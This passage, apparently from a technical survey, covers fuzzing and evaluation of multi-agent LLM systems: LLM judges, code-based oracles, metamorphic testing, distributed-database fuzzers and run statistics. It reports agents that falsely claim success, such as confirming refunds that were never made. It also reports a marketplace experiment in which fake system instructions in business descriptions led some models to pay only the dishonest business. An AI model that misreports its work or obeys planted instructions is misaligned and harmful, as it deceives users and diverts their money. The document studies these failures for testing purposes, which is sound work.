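| Joke Maker | 77.8% | 75% | 66.7% | 90% | 0 |

Two of these rows cast doubt on the measurements. In Game Creator, 100% coverage means that FLARE's runs showed every listed anomaly, such as agents carrying on after the end. FLARE's own rules count that as a failure, but FLARE reported no failures. Either the model that measured coverage recorded anomalies that didn't occur, the judging models missed them, or the list left them out.

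The four percentages for Joke Maker could all come from one list of behaviours only if that list had at least 180 entries, which is implausible for an application that tells jokes. The model more likely drew up a new list for each tool. If so, the percentages have different denominators, and a lead of one percentage point doesn't show that one tool did better than another.

A model therefore determines what there is to cover, how much of it a run covered and whether the run failed. People checked only the specifications. Three of FLARE's developers reviewed the 64 parts and found three errors. The paper gives no false-positive rate for the 56 failures and no results from repeated campaigns.

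FLARE's developers repeated the evaluation with Gemini 3 Pro in place of GPT-4.1. Agent-specific failures rose from 56 to 67, while intra-agent coverage fell by about ten points. The developers attribute the increase in failures to Gemini's better reasoning. But the swap changed the specifications, the lists and the verdicts at once, so some of the 11 extra failures could be false alarms.

Other tools measure coverage against a better-defined total. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) counts how many behaviours from an inventory the tests cover. The inventory comes from the written policies that customer-service agents must follow, so people can check it and keep it fixed. But it can't include behaviour that nobody thought to document, which is what a fuzzer is supposed to find.

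*AgentAssay* (2026) combines five coverage scores, including the share of the intended models that the tests have tried. It uses the geometric mean so that one weak score lowers the result more than it would in an ordinary average. If four scores are 90% and the tests have tried only one of four intended models, the combined score is (0.9⁴ × 0.25)^(1/5), or about 70%, rather than 77%.

### How often model judges are wrong

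*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared model judges with database records of what agents had done. The agents handled requests to a simulated airline, shop and telecoms company. In nearly half of the failed airline and shop runs, the agent ended by claiming success, for example by confirming a refund that wasn't in the database.

Advani tested five judge models with five prompts and scored how well each combination told these false successes from real ones. The score is the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. No combination scored above 0.65, even when the prompt included the full requirements of the task. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence of success. A simple classifier that weighs the words in a run scored 0.83 on new tasks, but it has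 to be trained on labelled runs, so the tester first needs a reliable oracle to label them. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

False successes made up only 3% of failures in the telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. This is one setting, but it suggests that a tester should give another participant a way to verify an agent's claims.

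Judges did much better in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), where the best one had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successful runs and on failed ones) of 90.9%. Its estimates of how often 24 agents succeeded closely tracked those of human reviewers.

That is good enough for ranking agents, but a fuzzer may have to find a few failures among many successes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs fail, and the judge correctly classifies 90.9% of the failures and 90.9% of the successes. It would catch about 18 failures and raise about 89 false alarms, so about five in six of its reports would be wrong.

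A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. The same benchmark contains cases that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. FLARE's two judges use the same underlying model and receive the same log and specification, so they probably share many errors. They also read only the beginning, middle and end of each agent's messages, so both could miss a mistake elsewhere.

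A judge's correct findings can still be lost if they are filed in the wrong category or never used. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their company's agent for ordering food and drink. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in 100 conversations, while the automatic check meant to block faulty versions flagged none. The judge, however, wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs in a set of 220 conversations. It could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of its 114 notes about order confirmations and shopping carts under brand voice. The automatic check didn't read those scores anyway, because it responded only to hangs and a few fixed rules. This is one company's system, but a tester who gives a judge a fixed list of failure types could easily make the same mistake.

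Planting known faults is one way to find out what a judge misses. *Mining Workflow Graphs* describes planting them in altered versions of the agents to see whether the generated tests and the judge catch them. These faults are all visible in the log and relevant to the test's criteria, so the judge will probably catch a larger share of them than of real faults.

### Oracles that don't need a judge

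Ordinary code can recognise some failures more reliably than a model can. *OmniStepBench* (2026) found 143 cases in which a judge gave an agent credit that the record of the run didn't support. Most commonly, the agent was stuck in a loop, and in other cases it had run out of time. A program could have detected both problems before the judge read anything.

The market of five traders from the previous section can illustrate several such oracles:

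- Conserved quantities: the coins in all accounts plus the payments on their way must always add up to the same total. If A's 60 coins are late but B's account already shows them, the total is 60 too high. This mostly catches faults in the market's software, because agents that can only send payments can't create coins.
- Protocol rules: every payment must match an offer or a debt, and no agent may spend coins it doesn't have. Code can also compare an agent's claim to have paid with the payment record.
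- Deadlock and timeout: if B waits for C's answer and C waits for B's, neither will act. Agents can also keep exchanging polite messages without getting anywhere, so the tester should limit the number of rounds in which no balance or agreement changes.
- Comparison with an undisturbed run: if everyone normally pays their debts but B defaults when a payment is late, the delay may have exposed a weakness. The two runs can also differ by chance, or because the disturbance left no good outcome available.

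Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, apply such rules to a detailed record of each run. They also replace the model's replies with prepared ones, so that a failure recurs every time. That makes faults in the surrounding code much easier to find, but to learn how the real agents would react, the tester has to check the same rules on live runs.

These oracles detect broken rules, but an agent can also make a bad decision without breaking one. A metamorphic relation can catch some of these decisions. It states how a program's output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a certain way. For example, sin(x) must equal sin(π − x), so a tester can check a sine function without knowing any of its values. *MR-Scout* (2023) describes the procedure, in which a tester runs the program on one input, derives a second input, runs the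 program again and checks whether the two results fit the relation.

*Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) applies the method to agents' reasoning by changing problems in ways that should preserve their meaning. Gupta's rewordings apply it to agents' actions, where the result to compare is the end state.

A model can also help write the relations. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes AutoMT, a tool in which one agent derives relations from traffic rules and another uses them to write tests for self-driving systems. This is safer than using a model to judge runs, because a person can check a relation once and then apply it to thousands of runs, whereas a judging model can make a new mistake on each one.

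### The same offers in a different order

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market that suits this method. Agents acting for customers look for a restaurant or a contractor, talk to the agents of several businesses and pay for an offer. Their instructions are to find a business that meets all the customer's requirements at the lowest price. This suggests the relation that a customer's agent should choose the same offer even if the offers arrive in a different order.

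Suppose three restaurants offer the meal a customer wants for $12, $10 and $11. Bansal and colleagues set the value of a suitable meal at twice the average price, or $22 here. The customer's gain is that value minus the price paid.

- First run: the offers arrive in the order $12, $10, $11. The agent takes the first, and the customer gains $10.
- Second run: the offers arrive in the order $10, $12, $11. The agent again takes the first, and the customer gains $12.

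The relation fails because the agent's choice changed when only the order of the offers did. The tester didn't need to know which offer was best to find this failure. But the relation doesn't detect consistent mistakes, so an agent that chose the $12 meal both times would pass.

Because agents may also choose differently by chance, the tester should repeat the test with each offer arriving first, second and third equally often. An agent that ignores the order will then choose each position about a third of the time. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, agents chose the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never chose the third. The least biased case was GPT-4.1 choosing contractors, where it chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%.

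The order of the search results mattered much less. When three identical businesses appeared in different positions, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. Testing the two relations separately therefore shows that these models can compare a list fairly but tend to accept an offer before the others arrive.

The relation is valid only if all the offers stay open and waiting is free, because otherwise accepting early may be sensible. To measure how well an agent compares offers, a tester should show it the offers only after all have arrived, and test separately whether it waits for better ones.

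A relation can also be an inequality. For example, a customer with more businesses to choose from shouldn't end up worse off, since the agent can ignore the extra ones. But when Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from three to 100, the customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. This relation might not hold in a market where customers compete for limited stock, because a wider choice for everyone also changes what is left for each of them.

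### Failures in which every agent follows its rules

A group of agents can produce a bad result even when each agent meets its specification. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) argues, for instance, that an agent that would not deceive anyone on its own may become part of a group that does. Checking each agent separately can't rule out such results.

A proof by example comes from de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*. They consider two groups of loan applicants who are equally creditworthy, but one group has short credit histories, so estimates of its creditworthiness are less certain. Each lending agent calculates

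score = estimated creditworthiness − caution × uncertainty

and approves everyone above a threshold. A local check confirms that applicants with the same score get the same decision. Every agent always passes. But suppose the uncertainty is 0.65 for the group with short histories and 0.30 for the other. With a caution of 0.3, the first group loses about 0.20 points and the second 0.09. With a caution of 1, they lose 0.65 and 0.30. The more cautious the lenders become, the fewer people from the first group get loans.

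In a simulation with 200 such lenders, the gap in approval rates grew from 0.05 to 0.41 without any violation of the local check. The lenders were formulas rather than language models, and the simulation made them more cautious over time by design, so it shows that this kind of failure is possible but not how common it is. A limit on the gap itself would have caught the failure immediately, but someone has to choose that limit. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues chose 0.05 for the simulation and say it isn't a legal standard.

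A tester can compare the result with the best one available instead of setting a fixed limit. Bansal and colleagues calculate the highest total gain their customers could achieve, so the shortfall measures how badly the market as a whole did. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) studies why groups of honest, competent agents fail to schedule meetings that a single agent with all the information could arrange. In the market of five traders, everyone can avoid borrowing if C lets B pay one round late. C is entitled to refuse, so no agent breaks a rule if B then defaults, but the tester can still record a collective failure because a better outcome was available. Calculating the best outcome is practical for a small market with clear goals, but much less so for an open population of agents whose owners want different things.

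*The CASE Framework* (2026) proposes measuring how failures spread with k, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. If k stays at 0.5, one failure leads to an average total of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 failures, including the first. At 0.9 the total is ten, and above 1 the failures can spread through the whole population. This measure works for missed payments, which are easy to count, but it would miss the lending problem, where no individual decision counts as a failure.

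Some failures may first appear as a change in what the population usually does. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues measure this with

M₂ = 1 − D / log 2

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Here it compares the decisions the agents make with the decisions the tester expects. M₂ is 1 if the two match exactly and 0 if they have nothing in common. If traders should accept half of all offers but accept 90%, M₂ is about 0.85.

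In a second simulation, M₂ typically raised an alarm 65 steps before the population broke a limit on prohibited actions, while counting the prohibited actions gave 12 steps' warning. But the researchers had designed the simulation so that the mix of permitted actions changed first. M₂ can't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, and it misses any harm that leaves the overall mix unchanged. It may be more useful as feedback for a fuzzer. The fuzzer could keep a perturbation as a seed if it produced an unusual mix of decisions, and use another oracle to decide whether the behaviour was a failure.

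The result may depend on the size of the population, whichever criterion a tester uses. *WolfSociety* (2026) measured how likely simulated financial societies were to fail with different numbers of agents and different shares of harmful ones. Larger societies failed at a smaller harmful share, although it took more harmful agents in total. A tester who finds that a market of ten agents can withstand two harmful ones therefore can't assume that a market of 1,000 would withstand 200.

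## Testing many interacting processes: distributed systems and simulated agent populations

Distributed databases are the closest thing in ordinary software to a population of agents. Each runs on several computers, called nodes, which hold copies of the same data and exchange messages to keep them in agreement. Any node can crash, and the network can delay or lose any message. Many of the worst bugs depend on the order of these events, so a tester can't reproduce them by saving one bad input. Testers have spent more than a decade learning how to disturb these systems and recognise their failures, while simulated markets of language-model agents are much newer.

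### A bug that depends on the order of events

Meng, Pîrlea and colleagues (2023), in *Greybox Fuzzing of Distributed Systems*, describe a bug in Dqlite, a distributed version of the SQLite database. Dqlite uses a protocol called Raft, in which the nodes elect a leader. The leader adds each change to a log and copies it to the other nodes, and the change becomes permanent once a majority has it. The bug needs the following sequence:

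1. Server 4 asks to leave the group. The leader, server 1, adds this change of membership to its log.
2. The network splits, and only server 2 receives the change.
3. Server 2's log has grown long, so server 2 saves a snapshot of its current state and deletes older entries. One of these is the last membership list that a majority had agreed on.
4. Server 1 crashes. The network recovers, and server 3 becomes the leader.
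5. Server 3 never received the change, so server 2 has to undo it. Server 2 looks for the previous membership list, doesn't find it and crashes.

Each of these events is ordinary, and a well-built database should survive any of them. Only the combination, in this order, makes it fail.

### Random faults and a strict check

Kyle Kingsbury's Jepsen, a testing library and consultancy, looks for such bugs in real databases. Its documentation describes a test in which several clients send requests to the database while a process called the nemesis introduces faults. The nemesis may crash or pause a node, split the network or change a clock. Jepsen records when each request started and ended and what it returned. A checker then searches this history for results the database should never give.

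Many databases promise strong serializability, which means that the results must look as if the requests had run one at a time, in an order that respects real time. Suppose one client changes a balance from 20 to 50 and receives a confirmation, and a second client then reads the balance and gets 20. The read must come before the change because it returned the old value, but it must also come after the change because it began after the confirmation. A checker can detect this without knowing what either client was trying to do. It draws an arrow from each operation to any that must follow it, and here the arrows form a loop, so no valid order exists.

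In *TigerBeetle 0.16.11*, Kingsbury (2025) used a check of this kind on TigerBeetle, a database for financial transfers. He also wrote a simplified version of the database, over 1,600 lines long, and compared its answers with those of the real one. The tests found seven crashes and two safety problems. The more serious safety problem was that queries with several conditions could leave out results. According to TigerBeetle's *Fuzzer Blind Spots (Meet Jepsen!)* (2025), this bug was in a component that had seemed well fuzzed.

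Kingsbury found it easy to write well-formed requests, but surprisingly hard to write requests that often succeeded or queries that returned anything. His generator had to track which accounts and transfers probably existed. Someone testing a market of agents would have the same difficulty, because an offer to a trader who has already left is well formed but reveals little.

Jepsen's tests have found many issues, including 96 in ParticleDB, a database that Jepsen describes as built for and with AI, but Jepsen warns that the tests can't prove a system correct. The same kind of check would work on the payment system of a simulated market, though not on the traders' decisions.

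### Mallory: learning which fault to try next

Jepsen injects faults at random or on a schedule that a person wrote, so it may repeatedly crash nodes without changing anything important. Meng, Pîrlea and colleagues built Mallory to add AFL-style feedback, which Jepsen lacks.

They first tried code coverage, but it soon stopped rising, because a node runs nearly the same code for every request. That is also the problem with code coverage for agents. Mallory uses the order of events instead:

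1. It records the messages between nodes, the clients' requests and selected events inside each node, such as taking a snapshot. A person marks these events in the code, which took about 20 minutes per system.
2. It combines the records into a timeline that shows which events could have influenced which others.
3. It reduces the timeline to a set of ordered pairs for each node, such as "snapshot before rollback".
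4. It compares this summary with earlier ones to decide whether the system has reached a new state.
5. It updates its estimate of how useful the last fault was and chooses the next one.

The third step is necessary because no two full timelines are identical, so a fuzzer that compared them directly would treat every run as new. The summaries also vary a little, even between undisturbed runs. Mallory therefore first collects summaries from undisturbed runs and sets its similarity threshold so that 90% of them count as the same state.

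To choose a fault, Mallory uses Q-learning, a standard method for learning by trial and error. It keeps a value Q for every combination of state and fault, starting at 0. After each fault, it calculates

new Q = 0.9 × old Q + 0.1 × (reward + 0.6 × best Q in the next state)

The reward is 0 if the next state is new and −1 if it is familiar. Suppose crashing a node in a certain state keeps leading to a familiar state, where the highest Q-value is still 0. The Q-value of that crash falls to −0.1, then to −0.19, and gradually approaches −1.

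Mallory chooses each fault with a probability proportional to e^Q. If the only alternative is a network split with a Q of 0, the chance of another crash falls from 50% to 47.5% after the first unproductive crash, and eventually towards 27%. The chance never reaches zero, which is useful because the same fault can have a different effect if it arrives a moment earlier or later.

Meng, Pîrlea and colleagues compared Mallory with Jepsen on six widely used databases and related systems, with ten 24-hour runs each. Mallory reached 54% more distinct states than Jepsen on average. But this count uses Mallory's own definition of a state, and Mallory's rewards are designed to increase it, so the bugs found are better evidence of how well Mallory works.

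Of 16 known bugs, Mallory found 14 and Jepsen found nine. Mallory was no faster on the four bugs that Jepsen found in less than 20 minutes. It did better on the harder ones, including five that Jepsen never found in 24 hours. Mallory found each of those five, one of which was the Dqlite bug, in six to 11 hours on average. Both tools missed two bugs that needed faults such as disk errors, which the researchers hadn't included. Mallory learns to choose faults from a list, which doesn't help if the right fault isn't on it. A language model might be more useful for suggesting faults to add to the list than for choosing from it.

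Mallory also found 22 new bugs, and developers confirmed 18 of them. Jepsen found only four of the 22, but this comparison favours Mallory because the systems' developers already used Jepsen and had presumably fixed many of the bugs it could find, as GCC's developers had done with Csmith.

### Using a formal model as a map

*Model-guided Fuzzing of Distributed Systems* (Gulcan, Ozkan and colleagues, 2024) presents ModelFuzz, which measures new behaviour differently. The "model" is a formal description of the protocol, not a language model. It is written in the specification language TLA+ and lists the states the system can be in and the events that lead from one to another.

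For example, a worker process might receive one message to run a task and another to clear its memory. If it clears its memory first, the task crashes. Both orders run exactly the same lines of code, so a coverage-guided fuzzer can't distinguish them.

ModelFuzz runs the real system with a random schedule of message deliveries, crashes and restarts. It translates the events into steps of the formal model and records which of the model's states the run reached. If any state is new, ModelFuzz keeps the schedule as a seed and mutates it, for example by swapping two deliveries or crashing a different node.

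The schedules use entries such as "deliver the next message from A to B", which don't refer to particular messages. Changing the delivery order can change what the nodes send later, so a schedule that named those later messages might become impossible to follow. The same notation would suit agents, whose wording changes from run to run.

On RedisRaft, which keeps copies of a Redis database consistent, ModelFuzz reached 2.6 times as many states as random testing. It found 12 of the 13 known and new bugs, while random testing found eight. But five of ModelFuzz's 12 bugs appeared in only one of its 21 runs, as did one of the eight from random testing. Without these, both methods found the same seven bugs, so ModelFuzz's lead could easily change in a repeat of the experiment.

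On etcd-raft, another implementation of Raft, ModelFuzz reached about as many states as random testing, partly because consulting the formal model took time. But it was the only method to find a new crash there.

Gulcan and colleagues also compared ModelFuzz with Mallory on RedisRaft for eight hours. Mallory appeared to reach new states at a steady rate throughout, because Raft gives each leader's term a new number and every election therefore produced a state that counted as new. When Gulcan and colleagues ignored the term number, the two tools performed about equally well.

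Simulations of agents contain many such counters, including round numbers, dates and account balances. A fuzzer that includes them in its definition of a state will find a "new" state in every run. But a definition can also leave out too much. The published formal model of Raft had no crashes or restarts, so Gulcan and colleagues had to add them before it could guide a search for bugs caused by crashes.

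### Replaying a whole run from one number

A bug that depends on timing may not recur when a developer tries to study it. Deterministic simulation testing solves this by putting every source of randomness under the tester's control. As eatonphil (2024) explains, the tester runs all the nodes on a single thread and injects faults. The simulator supplies the clock, network and disks, and sets when each message arrives.

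All the simulator's choices follow from one number, the random seed, which is unrelated to the seeds a fuzzer mutates. TigerBeetle's *Deterministic Simulation Testing* explains that this number and the exact version of the code are enough to reproduce any bug the simulator finds. One minute of simulation can cover what would take days of real-world testing. Some of this speed can come from skipping idle time. For example, the simulator in *Formal Model Guided Conformance Testing for Blockchains* (2025) moves its clock straight to the next event, because nothing changes in between.

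This only works if the database itself is deterministic. TigerBeetle's *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing* (2026) describes how its database avoids multithreading in the code that coordinates the nodes. The database's copies on different nodes end up identical byte for byte.

The choice of faults still matters. *Simulation Testing For Liveness* (TigerBeetle, 2023) recounts that TigerBeetle's simulator originally drew faults at random at every step. This worked well for testing safety, meaning that the system never does anything wrong. It was less suitable for testing liveness, meaning that the system eventually does what it should, because a database under constant faults may fail to answer simply when too few nodes are working. TigerBeetle therefore added a separate mode for testing liveness. Similarly, a tester who wants to know whether traders recover from a late payment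 has to stop disturbing them for long enough to find out.

### What testers lose when agents are random

An agent simulation can be deterministic in every part except the agents. *SenWorld* (2026) describes a simulator that records every event, fixes the order of simultaneous events and generates all its own random choices from one seed. The seed does not control an external language model, so an exact replay also needs a recording of the model's replies.

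Recorded replies are enough to reproduce a failure but not to explore variations of it. Suppose that in a recording, A's payment arrives on time and B thanks A for it. If a tester delays the payment, B's recorded thanks no longer make sense. From that point on, the agents have to produce new replies, and any difference in the outcome may be due to the delay or to chance.

Replay can fail even without a language model. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) reports tests on 24 saved states of a task in which tools failed at random and a fixed script replaced the agent. The researchers restored exact copies of each state and started the random-number generator from the same seed. The restored runs diverged from the original in nine of the 24 states in one setting and 20 in another, because the copies didn't record how far the generator had advanced.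 Comparing two restored copies didn't reveal the problem, since both started from the same wrong position. Saving the generator's position fixed it. When restarting a group of agents from a saved point, it therefore helps to check first that an unchanged run matches the original.

Without exact replay, failures are harder to confirm and explain, but a guided search is still possible. Mallory tests real clusters, where the faults it injects never occur at exactly the same moment twice, and it still finds more bugs than random testing. It first measures how much undisturbed runs vary, then looks for new behaviour, and the same approach would work for agents.

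The market of five traders shows what a timeline could add. In that market, A pays B, who needs the money to pay C. Suppose the fuzzer records four kinds of event for B: receiving a payment, making one, asking for more time and defaulting.

- If A's payment arrives on time, B's summary is "receive before pay".
- If the payment is one round late, B still has the money before its debt is due. The summary is the same, so the fuzzer discards the test.
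- If the payment is three rounds late and C agrees to wait, the summary also includes "ask before receive" and "ask before pay".
- If C refuses, the summary includes "ask before default".

The fuzzer would keep the last two tests without anyone telling it which delays matter. But the summaries don't show what the traders said, so a truthful request for more time and a dishonest one look the same unless the fuzzer records them as different kinds of event. A language model could label them, as one does for agents' behaviour in FLARE, but the model's mistakes would then affect which tests the fuzzer keeps.

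### A market that researchers disturbed by hand

Magentic Marketplace, introduced earlier, has been run with 33 customers and 99 businesses, and with 100 customers and 300 businesses. Bansal and colleagues also used the simulation to test dishonest businesses. They wrote five manipulations that a restaurant or contractor could put in its description:

- false awards and certificates
- invented reviews and customer numbers
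- warnings that competitors' food might be unsafe
- a fake system instruction telling customers' agents to choose this business
- a stronger version that claimed an emergency and told agents not to contact the competitors

The experiment measured how many payments the dishonest business received compared with a business that had an honest description. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost completely. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted too, although the stronger false instruction had some effect on Gemini. False instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to send every payment to the dishonest business. The two open models also paid more to businesses with false awards or reviews.

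All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may respond differently. The researchers also chose all five manipulations in advance, so a model that resists them might still fail against a sixth that a search would have found. The dishonest business could receive at most three payments, which suggests that each test involved only a few purchases rather than the whole market.

The table compares this work with the tests of distributed systems.

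| Work | Participants | What the tests changed | How they chose the changes | How they recognised trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kingsbury | 3 to 6 nodes | Crashes, pauses, network splits, clocks, stored data | Random faults within scenarios that a person designed | Consistency check and comparison with a simplified database |
| Meng, Pîrlea and colleagues | 5 or 9 nodes | The same faults as in existing Jepsen tests | Learned from event timelines | Memory errors, error logs, consistency check |
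| Gulcan and colleagues | 3 nodes in the Raft tests | Message order, crashes, restarts | Random mutation of schedules that reached new states | Crashes, failed internal checks, consistency check |
| Bansal and colleagues | Up to 400 agents in the full market | Businesses' descriptions | Researchers wrote them | Payments to the dishonest business |

Bansal and colleagues suggest that their simulation could also test sudden shocks and coordinated attacks, but they left both for later work. In their experiments, neither the agents nor the market adapted to earlier events, so a customer cheated once couldn't learn to avoid the same business.

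Neither Bansal and colleagues nor FLARE's developers used a language model to guide a search over perturbations of a large agent population. Bansal and colleagues studied a large population but did not run a search, and FLARE searches only small applications whose agents all work for the same user. Mallory and ModelFuzz search for disturbances, but neither uses a language model or tests agents.

### Do results from ten agents hold for hundreds?

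Bansal and colleagues state in their abstract that performance "degrades sharply with scale", but the experiment behind this claim, described earlier, varied the number of search results, not the number of agents.

Their larger market may also behave less like a population than one would expect from its 400 agents. The researchers designed the customers' orders so that an offer made for one customer wouldn't satisfy another. The customers don't trade with one another, and their agents don't learn from earlier purchases. The market is therefore close to being 100 separate shopping trips. Adding another 100 customers would probably change little for the first 100, though it could change a lot in a market with loans or limited stock.

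Tests of distributed databases use even fewer participants, but there are better reasons to generalise from them. The nodes normally run the same program and follow a protocol that should work for any reasonable number of nodes. Even so, a bug can depend on the number. Gulcan and colleagues planted one in etcd-raft that lowers the number of votes a leader needs from n/2 + 1 to n/3 + 1. If the program rounds the divisions down, the two rules compare like this:

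- with three nodes, both require two votes, so the bug has no effect
- with five nodes, the correct rule requires three votes and the faulty one only two, so two candidates can win the same election

Gulcan and colleagues report that every method found the bug with three nodes, so their version may have calculated the votes differently. But with the usual rounding, a tester who used only three nodes would miss the bug.

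Agents with different owners have no common protocol that would justify generalising from a small group. In simulated financial societies, larger societies failed with a smaller share of harmful agents, which also suggests that size can matter. A tester should therefore repeat the most important tests at several population sizes before relying on a result from ten agents.

The feedback also has to change with the number of agents. If a fuzzer distinguishes ten kinds of event, each agent can produce up to 100 ordered pairs of events, so five agents can produce up to 500 and 400 agents up to 40,000. With 40,000 possible pairs, almost every run could contain a new one, and the fuzzer would keep nearly every run. If it instead combined the pairs of all agents in the same role, a market with customers and businesses would have at most 200 pairs, however many agents took part. But combining them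 hides which agent did what, so a run in which one business cheats 50 customers could look the same as a run in which 50 businesses each cheat one customer. The fuzzer could recover some of that difference by recording how many agents produced each pair, in broad ranges like AFL's counts.

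## How many runs a stochastic system needs, and what a test costs

When a fuzzer crashes ordinary software, it saves the input, and a developer who runs that input again usually sees the same crash. The main exceptions are bugs that depend on timing, for which some database developers build deterministic simulators. Agents' behavior varies much more between runs. The same late payment may lead to a default in one run and a friendly extension in the next, so a tester can only say how often a failure happens. Measuring this takes repeated runs, and with a large population of agents, each run can take a thousand calls to a model.

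### Seeing a rare failure once

Suppose that a failure occurs in a share p of runs and that the runs are independent. The chance that n runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives the number of runs that will show the failure at least once with 95% confidence:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a failure in 2% of runs, this is −2.996 / −0.0202 ≈ 148.3, so the tester needs 149 runs.

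| Share of runs that fail | Runs needed to see one failure with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The same equation gives an upper bound on the failure rate when no run has failed. After n runs without a failure, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After 300 runs without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 1%.

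This bound covers only the kind of test the tester ran, so 300 repeats of one late payment give no bound for other late payments. It also assumes that the oracle catches every failure. With a judge that catches 90.9% of them, the bound after 300 runs rises from 1% to 1.1%. Fifty agents in one market don't count as 50 runs, because they react to each other and the whole market can collapse only once per run.

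A tester who is still searching for failures should run many perturbations once each and repeat only those that fail. Repeating every perturbation 149 times would take 14,900 runs for 100 perturbations.

### How much agents vary between runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested agents on 500 software repair tasks, using 12 combinations of model, settings and surrounding program. They ran each combination ten times on the full set of tasks, for 60,000 attempts in all. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst runs, depending on the combination.

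Each score is an average over 500 tasks, but a fuzzer works with single tasks, where results vary more from run to run. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time, so its results were mixed on about 37% of the tasks.

Setting the temperature to 0, so that the model should always choose the most likely next word, didn't remove the variation, because rounding and the way servers group requests still cause differences between runs. It also lowered one agent's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%, so a tester who uses this setting is testing a different system.

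Other measurements also show that a single run means little. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which covers 432 configurations with five runs each, about 54% of the variance in scores was noise between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports that a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense task in one run and 0.10 in another. Another model, Doubao, scored 0.10 in all three of its runs, and the paper suggests that its failure is deterministic. Three runs are weak evidence for that, because an agent that does well in 30% of runs will do badly in all three about a third of the time.

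*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much different parts of a run vary. Six models each attempted 19 office tasks ten times, using simulated tools that always gave the same answer to the same request. The average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the order of tool calls and 0.69 for their arguments, where 1 means identical. The agents' closing messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

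Agents completed 90% of the tasks correctly where the order of their tool calls was most consistent, and 61% elsewhere. Variation in the arguments had no clear link to success. A fuzzer that compares tool sequences would therefore flag fewer ordinary repeats as new behaviour than one that compares text. In a market, though, payment amounts are arguments, so the fuzzer can't ignore arguments altogether.

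Yagubyan also found that 60% of the first differences between runs appeared in the first two steps, which isn't surprising because his tasks took only about two or three tool calls on average. Bjarnason and colleagues' runs are better evidence that runs diverge early, because they were much longer and still often diverged within the first few percent of the text.

Showing that a perturbation caused a failure therefore takes many runs. Suppose that traders default in 10% of undisturbed runs and that a late payment raises this to 20%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, a tester needs about 200 runs with the delay and 200 without. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend choosing the number of runs with this kind of calculation, called a power analysis. Even with 64 trials per question, *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) reports wide confidence intervals.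 At a success rate of 50%, 64 trials leave an uncertainty of about 12 percentage points either way.

A tester can save some runs by starting with a few repeats of each test and adding more where the results disagree. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) treats agreement between runs as a measure of how far to trust an agent's answer, and a tester could use the same measure to decide how many times to repeat each test.

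### Estimating what the next run will find

The 3/n rule applies when no failure has appeared. More often, a campaign has found several kinds of failure and the tester wants to know how likely the next run is to show another. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, takes an answer from ecology. If many of the insect species in a net turned up only once, the forest probably holds many more that haven't turned up at all. In fuzzing, each run is one insect and each kind of behaviour is a species. The Good–Turing estimate is

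chance that the next run shows a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of runs

Suppose 200 runs of a market have produced six kinds of failure that occurred exactly once. The chance that the next run produces a new kind is about 6/200, or 3%, so the tester can expect to wait about 33 runs for one. This estimate works because any of the 200 runs could have come last. The last run produces a new kind of failure only if that kind appears in none of the other 199, and six of the 200 runs meet that condition.

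Böhme demonstrated the estimate on an image decoder that AFL had fuzzed for a week, counting each path through the code as a species:

- After 12 hours, AFL had run 63.6 million inputs and seen 447 paths once. The estimate was one new path per 142,000 inputs, or about every minute and a half.
- After 24 hours, it had run 124.8 million inputs and seen 95 paths once. The estimate was one new path per 1.3 million inputs, or about every 15 minutes.

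AFL's own display showed only the time since the last new path, which was 18 minutes at the first check and 31 seconds at the second. A tester who relied on that figure would have thought the campaign was speeding up.

Two hundred runs are a tiny sample by comparison. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses the same estimate for another purpose, quotes a guarantee on its error. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error after N samples is at most

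1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / N)

For 200 runs and 95% confidence, that is 0.36, so the guarantee only rules out true values above 39%. This is a worst case that holds for any distribution. Typical errors are far smaller, but the 3% is still only a rough guide.

### When the estimate goes wrong

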